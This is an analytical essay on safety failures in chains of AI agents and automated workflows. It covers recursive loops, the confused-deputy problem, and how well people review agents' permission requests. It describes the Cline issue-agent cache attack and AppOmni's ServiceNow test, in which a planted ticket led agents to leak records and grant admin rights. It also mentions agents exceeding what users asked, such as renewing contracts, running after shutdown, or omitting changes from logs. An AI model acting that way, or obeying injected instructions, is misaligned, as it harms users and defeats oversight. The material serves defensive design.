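GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, applies a similar rule to its workflows, automated jobs that start when something happens in a code repository. A workflow normally acts with a temporary credential called GITHUB_TOKEN. According to GitHub's *Trigger a workflow*, most events caused with this credential do not start another workflow. If a workflow that runs on every code change makes a change itself, that change does not start another run. The rule also covers loops between several workflows, because they all use the same kind of credential.

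There are two exceptions. A workflow can deliberately start another by sending a "dispatch" event. If a workflow opens or updates a pull request, the resulting jobs wait until a person with write access approves them.

The rule can also stop a chain that the operator wanted. In *Action that opens a PR not trigger another workflow*, a post on GitHub's community forum, a user describes one workflow that opens a pull request and a second that should run on every new pull request but never started. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, an older edition of the documentation, suggests using a personal access token or the credential of a separate app. Events caused with those credentials do start workflows, so the wanted chain can run, but the rule no longer stops unwanted ones.

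Agents may bypass the safeguard without anyone intending it. Anthropic's scheduled agents submit code through their user's linked account, so GitHub would presumably treat the change as the user's and start every workflow that responds to it.

### Counting the steps

A hop count is a number that travels with an event and goes up by one at each stage. When it reaches a limit, the next stage does not run. Unlike a rule about senders, a hop count lets programs trigger one another and stops them only when the sequence gets too long.

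AWS uses a hop count in Lambda, a service that runs a customer's program whenever a chosen event occurs. A common fault is a program that reads a message from a queue and writes its result back to the same queue, which starts the program again. AWS (2023) introduced a check that stops this loop after 16 rounds. AWS shows that the count travels in a short header, where an entry such as "43e12f0f:5" means the same original event has already caused program 43e12f0f to run five times. By August 2026, AWS (2026) had extended the check to all its commercial regions, and it is on by default.

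The count works only if every service in the loop passes it on. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* lists four services besides Lambda with which it works. If the loop also passes through a different service, such as the database DynamoDB, Lambda cannot detect the loop. Language-model agents make this problem worse because they write new messages instead of forwarding old ones. When agent C announces a film, Discord receives an ordinary chat message with no record of the request behind it, and a price on a web page has no record of what led to it either. The operator would have to attach the count outside the text the model writes and have the program that runs each agent copy it.

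When a chain crosses between organisations, the organisations also have to agree on who enforces the limit. The IETF's *draft-palme-autosub-02*, an early proposal for the email label, included such a count. One version counted down, which put the sender in charge of stopping the loop, and the next counted up and left that to the recipient. Counting up is probably safer for a stage that receives events from strangers, because it can apply its own limit. Both methods fail if any earlier stage resets the count to its starting value.

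Even a correct count limits only the length of a sequence, so if every event causes two more, a limit of 16 steps still allows 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁵ = 65,535 runs. The limit can also be too low for legitimate work, such as fetching a long list one page at a time, where each page triggers the request for the next. AWS lets customers turn the check off for such programs but advises against the design.

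The operator also has to find out that Lambda has stopped a loop. Lambda updates a counter of blocked runs immediately, but AWS warns that the email and the notice on the customer's status page can take up to three and a half hours. Lambda can also send the blocked event to a separate queue for inspection. If that queue triggers the same program, it creates a second loop, which Lambda also stops unless the operator has turned off loop detection.

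### Limits on money, time and speed

AWS recommends billing alarms and alerts about unusual activity for loops that its hop count can't detect. An alarm only notifies someone, unlike a spending limit, which stops the work. Both respond to any expensive loop, including kinds that nobody foresaw.

The loops in this section used little computing. The booksellers' programs used almost none. Ash and Flux used about 60,000 tokens in at least nine days, while Elastic's Initial Triage agent uses about 50,000 on a single alert. A usage limit high enough for normal work would not have stopped these loops. A limit on each run is even weaker, because a loop consists of many short runs that each stay under it. The operator has to add up the usage of all the runs that stem from one original event, which requires a trace that links them.

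An expiry time ends a job at a set moment unless somebody renews it. It would have ended Ash's two scripts and Flux's scheduled job, which used few tokens and received no messages that a hop count could track. Claude Code's limit on how long a watch can run works this way, although it also cuts off the studio's healthy 38-minute render. A time limit on each run would not have stopped the conversation between Ash and Flux, because every message started a new run. The expiry would have had to apply to the instruction, for example by telling the watcher to stop passing on messages after one day.

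A rate limit caps how many events a stage handles in an hour. It leaves *m* unchanged, so the loop continues at a slower pace. A limit is most useful when *m* is well above 1. If each event causes two more within a minute, a chain without a limit would be handling more than a thousand new events a minute after ten minutes, whereas a limit of 100 an hour gives the operator time to notice. No reasonable limit would have affected the booksellers' prices, which changed only once a day. A limit also forces the stage to delay or drop legitimate events during a busy hour, as happens under Anthropic's hourly cap.

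The operator also has to limit the right quantity. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher sent an agent just over ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes, until the owner confirmed that the email server was overloaded. A limit of 100 messages an hour would have let all of them through.

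## Two security cases in which a weak stage reached a powerful one

Most of the faults described so far were accidents. An outsider can also misuse a chain deliberately through prompt injection, by putting an instruction into something that one of its agents will read. If the agent obeys, it acts for the outsider with whatever permissions it has, and the effects can reach later stages that the outsider cannot contact.

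*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. This is because the model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as a single text, and has no built-in way to distinguish commands from material it should only read.

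Databases have a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form can run as a command. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the text to the database separately. Language models have no such separation, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Marking outside text as data makes an attack harder, but blocking known phrases does little because attackers can always find new wording.

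An attacker who can keep trying may need only a small chance of success. If each attempt on an agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An operator who logs failed attempts may notice the attack, but also has to limit what a successful attempt can do. In a chain, the limits on one agent may be weaker than they look, because its output can trigger another agent with fewer limits.

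### Cline's issue agent and its nightly release

Cline develops an open-source coding agent on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue" to report a bug or suggest a feature. On 21 December 2025, Cline added an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude and started whenever someone opened an issue. The agent could read Cline's code, reply to issues and run programs on its temporary machine. It could not change the code, and it had no credentials for publishing new versions.

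Every night, a separate scheduled job built and published a test version of Cline. It never read issues. To save time, it reused outside code that earlier runs had stored in a cache. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, explains that every workflow in a GitHub repository can use the repository's cache, even without being set up to do so. Anyone who took control of the issue agent could therefore leave altered files in the cache. The nightly job would then load and run those files, exposing its publishing credentials to the attacker.

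The cache worked as a handoff between the issue agent and the release job, although Cline had not arranged them as a chain and the agent did not trigger the job. Willison (2026) notes that both workflows stored files under the same key, so nothing distinguished a file left by the issue agent from one the release job had stored.

In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan explains that the credentials for publishing test versions could also publish the version that ordinary users install. Khan had found the weakness and reported it privately, but Cline did not act until he made it public.

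| Date | What happened |
| :- | :- |
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; within 30 minutes, Cline removes the agent and begins replacing its credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they have working Cline credentials, and Khan informs Cline |
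| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that all the old credentials are invalid |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone publishes an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version and, around the same time, cancels the credential the attacker used |

The unauthorised package was live for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, the framework Shapira and colleagues used for their agents, on users' machines without their consent. Rizwan reports that Cline found no malicious code in the package and that nobody gained access to user data. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes a report that the program had about 90,000 downloads a week, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours at a steady rate. The same weakness exposed Cline's extension for code editors, which has had five million installs, and the damage could have been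 much greater if Cline had not successfully replaced the extension's credentials on 9 February.

Nobody has confirmed how the attacker obtained the token, a secret code used as a credential for the software registry npm. Rizwan explains how someone could have taken it through the issue agent and the cache, but does not claim to know that this happened. Khan found unusual failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February and took them as signs that someone had tampered with the cache. He considers the issue agent the most obvious way in, though not a proven one. He tested the weakness only on his own copy of the repository, where the agent followed the planted instruction every time.

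People at Cline also made serious mistakes. They left Khan's report unresolved for 39 days, which Cline later called unacceptable. When they replaced the credentials, they deleted the wrong npm token. As with the studio's black film, they then relied on a reported status. A management page showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one. Trying the old token would have revealed the mistake, and Cline now requires a check of the credential itself. The anonymous message had also given Cline a week's warning.

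### ServiceNow's agents that recruit one another

ServiceNow sells software for handling companies' support requests and other internal work. In its Now Assist product, an agent that can't finish a task alone can recruit another agent, even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported that an attacker could exploit this feature.

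The attack relied on default settings. ServiceNow's software grouped agents on the same channel into one team and made them visible to each other, and the default language model supported agents recruiting one another. Administrators might not know that their agents could work together.

Costello tested this with an account that could create support tickets but not read other people's. He used it to submit a ticket containing instructions for whichever agent read it. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent was only meant to read and categorise tickets, but it recruited a second agent that could change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's own, where he could read them. In other tests, agents gave his account administrator rights or sent data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was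 on throughout.

The agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the task, not those of the person who had written the ticket. The sorting agent was weak only because it had few tools. Once it found another agent with better tools, that agent used them with the administrator's permissions.

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow replied that this behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to make the risk clearer. The reply is reasonable in that no component malfunctioned and an administrator could have changed the settings. But clearer documentation helps only administrators who read it, and Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the settings are easy to overlook.

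There is no public evidence that anyone used this method against a real company. AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*, an entry on ServiceNow's product, lists Costello's finding as risk research, not as an incident. The finding was good publicity for AppOmni (2025), which on 19 November launched a product to detect such attacks. That doesn't make the tests wrong, and ServiceNow apparently did not dispute them.

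### The confused deputy

Both cases involve what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that has authority and uses it for someone who lacks it. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about the computing company Tymshare. Its customers shared a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store statistics there. Customers could also choose a file for its debugging output, and one chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer presumably had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

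The compiler was serving two parties, Tymshare and the customer, and could not specify whose permission it was using for which file. According to Hardy, each rule added to loosen access created a security hole in some other program, and each rule added to tighten it broke programs that had worked. He preferred to have the customer send permission for one specific output file along with the request. A customer with no right to the billing file would have had no permission to send. Hardy's company made an operating system based on this idea, so he was not a neutral judge of it.

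In Cline's chain, the deputy was the release job, which had authority to publish and could be made to run an outsider's files. In Costello's test, the deputy was the agent that used the administrator's permissions to change records for the benefit of the ticket's author.

Agents are harder to protect than Hardy's compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's decisions depend on its prompt and vary between runs, and that an attacker's request can arrive inside a document or an email. At Tymshare, the file name arrived where the compiler expected a file name. Agents also tend to trust one another. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a request. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) warns that a powerful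 agent may therefore accept a forged message from a weaker one that an attacker controls.

### Why checking each stage misses the fault

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* follows one such request through a chain. A user allows an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user allowed the first agent only to read. The finance agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service checks the credential and finds nothing wrong, because it has no record that the request came from a stranger's email.

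Someone who reviewed each stage separately would probably approve them all. The first agent needs to read the inbox, and the finance agent needs to make payments. Likewise, Cline's issue agent had no publishing credentials, and its release job needed them to publish. The fault lies in the connection between stages, which does not appear in either stage's list of permissions.

An operator therefore needs to know a stage's effective reach, which includes its own permissions and those of every later stage that trusts its output. If *P*(*s*) stands for the permissions of stage *s*, and *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the stages that act directly on its output, its reach *R*(*s*) is:

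*R*(*s*) = *P*(*s*) ∪ *R*(*t*₁) ∪ *R*(*t*₂) ∪ …

The symbol ∪ means that the sets of permissions are combined.

| Stage | Its own permissions or tools | What acts on its output | What it can reach |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Cline's issue agent | Read code, reply to issues, run programs on a temporary machine | The nightly release job | Publishing a new version of Cline |
| ServiceNow's sorting agent | Read and categorise tickets | The agent that changes records | Changing records with the administrator's permissions |
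| The film studio's agent A | Edit scenes, submit render jobs | The render program, then agents B and C | Emailing customers in the studio's name |

The number of connections grows faster than the number of stages. In a team of ten agents that can all recruit one another, an operator has ten sets of permissions to check but 10 × 9 = 90 possible handoffs. Indirect connections, such as Cline's cache, add to that total.

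The formula gives the most that a stage could reach, but its actual reach depends on what the handoff carries. In the film studio, agent C sends a fixed message with a link. An attacker who controlled agent A could cause customers to receive the wrong film, but could not choose the words of the email. If agent C wrote each email from agent A's notes, the attacker could also influence the text. An operator can therefore reduce a stage's reach by restricting its output. If an issue agent can only choose one of five labels and has no other way to pass anything on, a successful attack can only mislabel an issue.

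A checkpoint can also limit what a stage can affect, but only if there is no way around it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises operators to identify the most serious effect an agent can complete before another independent decision is required. Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve its ordinary releases, but anyone holding the stolen token could publish to npm directly, without that approval.

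### Fewer tools and separate storage

The simplest remedy is to give few tools to any stage that reads public text. Cline removed its issue agent and decided that future ones could only read, not run programs. Khan had suggested a less drastic change, an agent that could read files and use only the GitHub commands needed to sort issues. Either way, Cline's developers have to do more of the work the agent was supposed to do.

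David C cites a more general rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more permissions than that person. Under this rule, the sorting agent in Costello's test would have lost access to other people's tickets as soon as it opened the attacker's, which would have stopped the attack. But the rule would also stop much legitimate work. An agent comparing ten customers' tickets to find a common fault could use only the permissions that all ten share, which may not include reading one another's tickets. Agents are often most useful when they can both read outside messages and act on them, and the rule limits their ability to do both.

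Separate storage has a much smaller downside. Cline stopped using the cache in every workflow that handles publishing credentials, so those workflows must fetch or rebuild their material each time. Khan estimates that this adds a few minutes to each build, which hardly matters for a job that runs overnight. He also recommends publishing test versions under a different name with their own credentials, so that a stolen test credential could not be used to publish the main product.

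ServiceNow customers can separate agents in a similar way, and AppOmni recommends dividing them into teams that each handle one task. Splitting ten agents into two teams of five would reduce the possible handoffs from 90 to 40 (2 × 5 × 4). More importantly, an agent that reads strangers' tickets could no longer hand work to one on the other team that changes records. The operator would have to set up any useful connection between the teams deliberately, which is more work but makes the connection visible.

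### Credentials for one task

Cline's npm token stayed valid until someone cancelled it. If the attacker took it through the issue agent and the cache, they did so at least a week before the unauthorised release, because Cline had closed that route on 9 February. A token that expired after an hour would have been useless by the time of the release. Cline no longer uses long-lived npm tokens, and each new version now carries a record of the source code and workflow run that produced it.

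A short credential lifetime does not protect against an attacker who controls the release job while it runs, because the job has a valid credential then. A short lifetime can also interrupt legitimate work. In the film studio, a 30-minute credential would expire before the 38-minute render finished, so the operator would need a safe way to renew it.

The credential should also cover only the task. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it to continue its work. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a new contract. A credential that worked only for approved invoices would stop the renewal, though someone would have to define "approved invoice" precisely enough for a program to check.

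Stopping an agent's work and cancelling its credentials are separate steps, and neither guarantees the other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that keep running after the agent supervising them is shut down. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes automatic circuit breakers that cancel credentials along the whole chain when one agent behaves suspiciously. This would contain an attack faster than a person could, but a false alarm would stop every stage that depended on those credentials.

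### Permissions that shrink along the chain

Several recent papers propose that an agent should never pass on more authority than it has. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) expresses this for a chain of *k* stages as:

*P*(*s*ₖ) ⊆ *P*(*s*ₖ₋₁) ⊆ … ⊆ *P*(*s*₁)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. In the invoice example, the user gave the first agent only read permission, so the finance agent would receive at most read permission, and the payment would fail.

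For this to work, something other than the agents has to enforce the limit. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that existing systems can record who delegated a task to whom without reducing anyone's permissions along the way. Such a record helps an investigator afterwards but does not prevent the payment. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a design in which each agent gives the next one a signed token with narrower permissions. Before an action, a program checks every token back to the original, without relying on earlier checks. If someone has cancelled any token in the sequence, the action fails.

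ServiceNow offers a version of this called role masking, which was available before Costello's report (ServiceNow, *Role masking in Now Assist AI agents*, 2025). An administrator lists the roles that a workflow, an agent or a tool may use. Each component gets only the roles that are both on its list and available from the stage before. Suppose an administrator can read tickets, change tickets and manage users. If the workflow's list contains only reading and changing tickets, the workflow can't manage users. If the agent's list contains reading tickets and managing users, the agent can only read tickets, because managing users isn't available from the workflow.

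However, the chain can regain permissions. ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* (2026) explains that a workflow or agent can instead run as a fixed "AI user", which has its own roles and no mask. An agent configured this way could manage users even if the workflow that called it could not. Operators may need this option for legitimate work, but any stage that uses it could become a confused deputy.

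Role masking also starts from the permissions of the person who runs the agent. In Costello's test, that person was the administrator, not the attacker. A strict mask on the agent that changed records could have limited the damage, but it would not have taken the attacker's permissions into account. Checking who may start the agent would not have helped either, since the administrator was allowed to start it. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) stresses that access lists control who can use an agent, not what it can do afterwards. The list of permitted senders on a Claude Code channel has the same limitation if a trusted producer forwards a stranger's text.

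Shrinking permissions at each delegation would not have protected Cline, because the issue agent never delegated anything to the release job. The release job started on its own schedule with its own credentials, and the only connection between the two was the cache they shared.

A strict rule would also break some useful chains. The film studio's producer may have no right to email customers, so agent C would lose that right too, and no customer would receive a film. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem because it had to write statistics to a file that customers could not change themselves. The studio could give agent C its own permission to send one fixed message to the customer named in the order. That would make the chain work again, but the operator would have to design the exception carefully.

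Shrinking an agent's permissions also does not prevent harmful combinations of permitted actions. An agent that may both read customer records and send email can leak the records. *Bounded Agents* argues that an agent's permissions should therefore depend on what it has already done. For example, a system could block outgoing email once the agent had opened a confidential record. The system would need to track the agent's actions, and it would sometimes block a harmless email.

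### Supervised execution for powerful agents

Powerful agents can also wait for a person's approval. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* calls this supervised execution. AppOmni recommends it for any tool that reads or changes records or sends email. It reports that the attacks worked only when tools could run without approval. ServiceNow has a setting that lets all of an agent's tools run without approval if at least one of them can. It is off by default, and Costello advises administrators to leave it off.

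Supervision makes the chain wait, perhaps overnight, and takes up time the agents were meant to save. OpenAI warns that employees may switch to tools with fewer controls if approvals become too much of a nuisance. An operator can limit requests by requiring approval only for actions with serious consequences. But the choice of actions matters, because approval before an agent sends an email does not undo its earlier access to confidential data.

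The person also needs enough information to decide. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the data involved and the destination, not just the name of a familiar tool. In Costello's test, a request to "update ticket" would have looked routine. The administrator could have recognised the attack only if the request had also shown that the new text came from someone else's confidential ticket.

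## What people do when asked to approve each step

Supervised execution protects a chain only if the person approving an action would notice a bad one. Coding agents offer useful evidence on this because they ask for permission often and their makers can count the answers. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic has published several sets of figures on how people responded to these requests from its own product, and it used the latest figures to justify asking less often.

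### A 97 per cent approval rate

Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the classifier that can answer these prompts in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. Neither post says how many prompts or users it counted.

Anthropic suspects that many people approve prompts without reading them, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The approval rate can't show whether people read the prompts. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who approves everything has an approval rate of 100 per cent, and someone who reads every request and rejects only the dangerous one has a rate of 99.9 per cent. The rate also leaves out requests that people no longer receive, and a quarter of interactive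 sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Other data could show whether people review requests or approve them out of habit. Experts could grade a random sample of approved requests and count how many should have been refused. Response times could reveal approvals given without reading, since nobody can read a long command in half a second. The most direct test is to plant requests known to be dangerous and see who refuses them.

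Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't approve everything automatically. But a rejected plan wasn't necessarily dangerous, because the user may have preferred another approach.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code use full automatic approval more often than new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Among people who had signed up since late September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent. New users interrupted 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent.

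Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when necessary. This is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many errors users caught. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrections in 32 per cent, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also requires somebody to be watching, and there may be nobody watching when an alert starts a chain at three in the morning.

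### One dangerous command per session

For its August post, Anthropic paid a research company to test directly how people respond to permission prompts. The company had 1,053 professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

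The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). Testers stopped about 17 per cent of commands early in a session but about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

In this setting, most approvals evidently involved little scrutiny. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, however, and a developer whose database was at risk would probably check more carefully. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

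The post gives no false-alarm rate for this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic's earlier post reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent on 10,000 actions from ordinary work. The classifier also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Those misses should count for far more than a clean result on invented attacks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

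The August figures also show how much a person adds to the classifier. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16:

116 × 0.136 ≈ 16

Together, the testers and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Some commands presumably looked harmless to both. An operator therefore can't assume that a person who reviews the commands an automatic check lets through provides a second, independent check. The same problem arises when two models check each other.

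### Why supervisors stop noticing

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's proposal too readily automation bias, and the related habit of checking the machine too little complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. A developer who answers permission prompts while writing something else is in that position.

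*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined the problem in process plants and on flight decks. An operator who only monitors a plant gradually loses the skill to run it, yet has to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual. An operator who suddenly has to take over must also make decisions with very little information. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

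Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People asked to approve each step can likewise click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They cite experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The evidence suggests that operators are likely to lose skill, but it doesn't show how quickly.

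### Requests that leave out what matters

Even an attentive reviewer can miss the harm in a vague request, like the "update ticket" in Costello's test. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases and had approved a prompt that did not reveal the effect in 31, with a few reports in both groups. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Since the reports all describe damage, they don't show how often people prevented it.

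*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether setting rules in advance protects people better. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group decided on every action, and a second relied on an automatic reviewer. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

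The group with rules did worst. Its 35 members allowed 148 of the 245 unrequested actions they faced, or 60 per cent. The group that decided on every action blocked about 20 percentage points more, and so still allowed about 40 per cent. The rules did little because people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved most of the resulting prompts. They saw fewer prompts than the first group, about 11 instead of 18, so cutting the number of prompts did not by itself improve their decisions. Some participants may have welcomed the extra actions, though, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

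*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. This is often the case in a chain. For example, whether agent C should email a film depends on what the producer typed several handoffs earlier.

The same problem arises for Anthropic's classifier when one agent starts another. To the second agent, the first agent's instruction looks like a request from the user, so every task seems authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the first agent issues it, while it is still possible to tell whether the user asked for it. In a chain linked only by a folder or a ticket, no agent directly instructs another, so there is no equivalent point for this check. This is another reason to pass the original request along with the job.

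### Twenty-seven hours of review a day

Suppose the film studio grows to 200 runs a day, and a person needs two minutes to review the result of one stage. Reviewing all four stages takes:

200 × 4 × 2 = 1,600 minutes ≈ 27 hours

Reviewing only agent C's email, the one step that nobody can take back, takes:

200 × 2 = 400 minutes ≈ 6.7 hours

The first option would occupy more than three people for eight hours each, without a break. The second would fill most of one person's day. Two minutes may be enough to watch a 20-second film and compare it with the order, but not to check a code change or one of Elastic's case files.

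If requests arrive around the clock but reviewers work eight hours a day, two-thirds of the requests have to wait an average of eight hours.

Adding more review can make a chain less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. Its results come from a model of a reviewer who tires, not from observing people, but Anthropic's test allows a rough calculation of the trade-off. If reviewers catch 17 per cent of the dangerous requests on a short list and 5 per cent of those on a long one, they catch more with the short list as long as it contains more than about 30 per cent of the dangerous requests. A fairly crude filter could select that share, though reviewers would still miss most of the dangerous requests on the short list.

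### Where to put a checkpoint

The table compares four ways to review the studio's 200 daily runs. The random sample covers 20 runs, each through all four stages.

| Choice | Time per day | What it can catch | What it misses |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Approve every step | 27 hours | Errors visible within a stage, before the next stage builds on them | Whatever tired reviewers overlook, and faults that lie between stages |
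| Approve only the email | 6.7 hours | Bad films and wrong addresses, before the customer sees them | Wasted renders, films that never reach agent C, and damage at earlier stages |
| Inspect a random sample | 2.7 hours | Common faults, including bad methods behind good results | Most rare faults, and every error outside the sample |
| Review every film afterwards and undo mistakes | 6.7 hours | Errors that someone can reverse in time | Anything the customer has already seen or acted on |

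The advantage of approving every step is that an error is easiest to find before later agents have built on it, as in Singh and Pawar's experiment. But a person who approves each stage separately can still overlook a dangerous connection between stages.

Approving only irreversible steps would interrupt a chain much less. Anthropic examined nearly a million agent actions on its API, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But Claude classified each action separately, without seeing longer sequences, and in a chain a later stage can make an earlier action irreversible. For example, the studio can delete a film from the published folder, but once agent C has sent the link, the customer may already have watched it. Expensive steps may also need a checkpoint, such as agent A's fifth render of the same film.

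The person at this checkpoint should also be able to correct a result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an option in AWS's agent service that lets a person edit an action's details or add context before the action runs. With such an option, the studio's reviewer could fix a wrong address without restarting the job.

Someone who reviews only the final product may not see how the chain made it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then combine them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's test, and the researchers found the mistake only when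 they looked at the agent's steps. With a different fly, the same method could have given a wrong answer. In the studio, agent A might put the right logo into one customer's film by changing a template that all customers share. The reviewer would see nothing wrong with that film, but another customer would later get the wrong logo.

A full record of every step would not necessarily help the reviewer. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A few well-chosen facts are more useful. The biologist in their study first checks whether the traces of a fly's left and right legs alternate, as they should when it walks. Alongside the film, the studio could show its reviewer the producer's message, the logo file, the list of files that agent A changed and the customer's address.

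A random sample finds common faults quickly. If the chain fails in 11.5 per cent of runs, as in the earlier calculation, a daily sample of 20 runs will include at least one failure on about 91 per cent of days. But a fault that affects one run in 1,000 occurs only about every five days, and the sample catches one occurrence in ten, so finding it takes about 50 days on average. A sample can also include cases the chain has dismissed, such as closed alerts, which a reviewer at the end of the chain never sees.

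Reviewing results afterwards lets the chain run without waiting, but someone has to notice each error while it can still be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. The studio could also make email mistakes easier to undo by holding each message for an hour before sending it. Undoing a mistake has to cover everything the agents did. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel of the network company Extreme Networks imagines an agent that repairs a network at night. A person reads the log in the morning and considers the matter closed, but the log omits three other changes the agent made.

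The studio would cover more kinds of failure by combining a checkpoint before the email with a small sample of complete runs than by using either alone. The combination would take about nine hours of work a day. The studio should also test its reviewer by occasionally planting a bad film that cannot reach a customer. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep its operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. A few planted films should do less damage to that trust if the studio explains each one right after the reviewer's decision.

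### Who bears the risk of fewer checks

Nispel argues that reviewing every action stops companies from getting the full benefit of agents and can turn approval into a formality. Anthropic also opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action, because such rules would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Both have products to sell, but the studio's figures support them. Few studios would pay for 27 hours of review a day, and reviewers who did no better than Anthropic's testers would still miss most dangerous actions.

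A reviewer with no real chance of catching errors may also serve mainly as someone to blame. Passi and Singh use an existing term for such people, "moral crumple zones", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An operator who keeps an ineffective checkpoint can blame the person who clicked "approve", even if that person had only two minutes to decide and half the relevant information.

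But an operator that removes a checkpoint saves itself time, while the resulting errors may harm other people. Developers who turn off permission prompts on their own laptops mostly risk their own files. In a chain that emails customers or publishes software, the same decision exposes people who had no say in it. Cline's users, for example, weren't asked whether an agent that reads strangers' messages should share a cache with the release job. Experienced users approve more automatically, which shows how much risk they accept for themselves but is little evidence of what their customers would accept. The law also requires human oversight for some uses.

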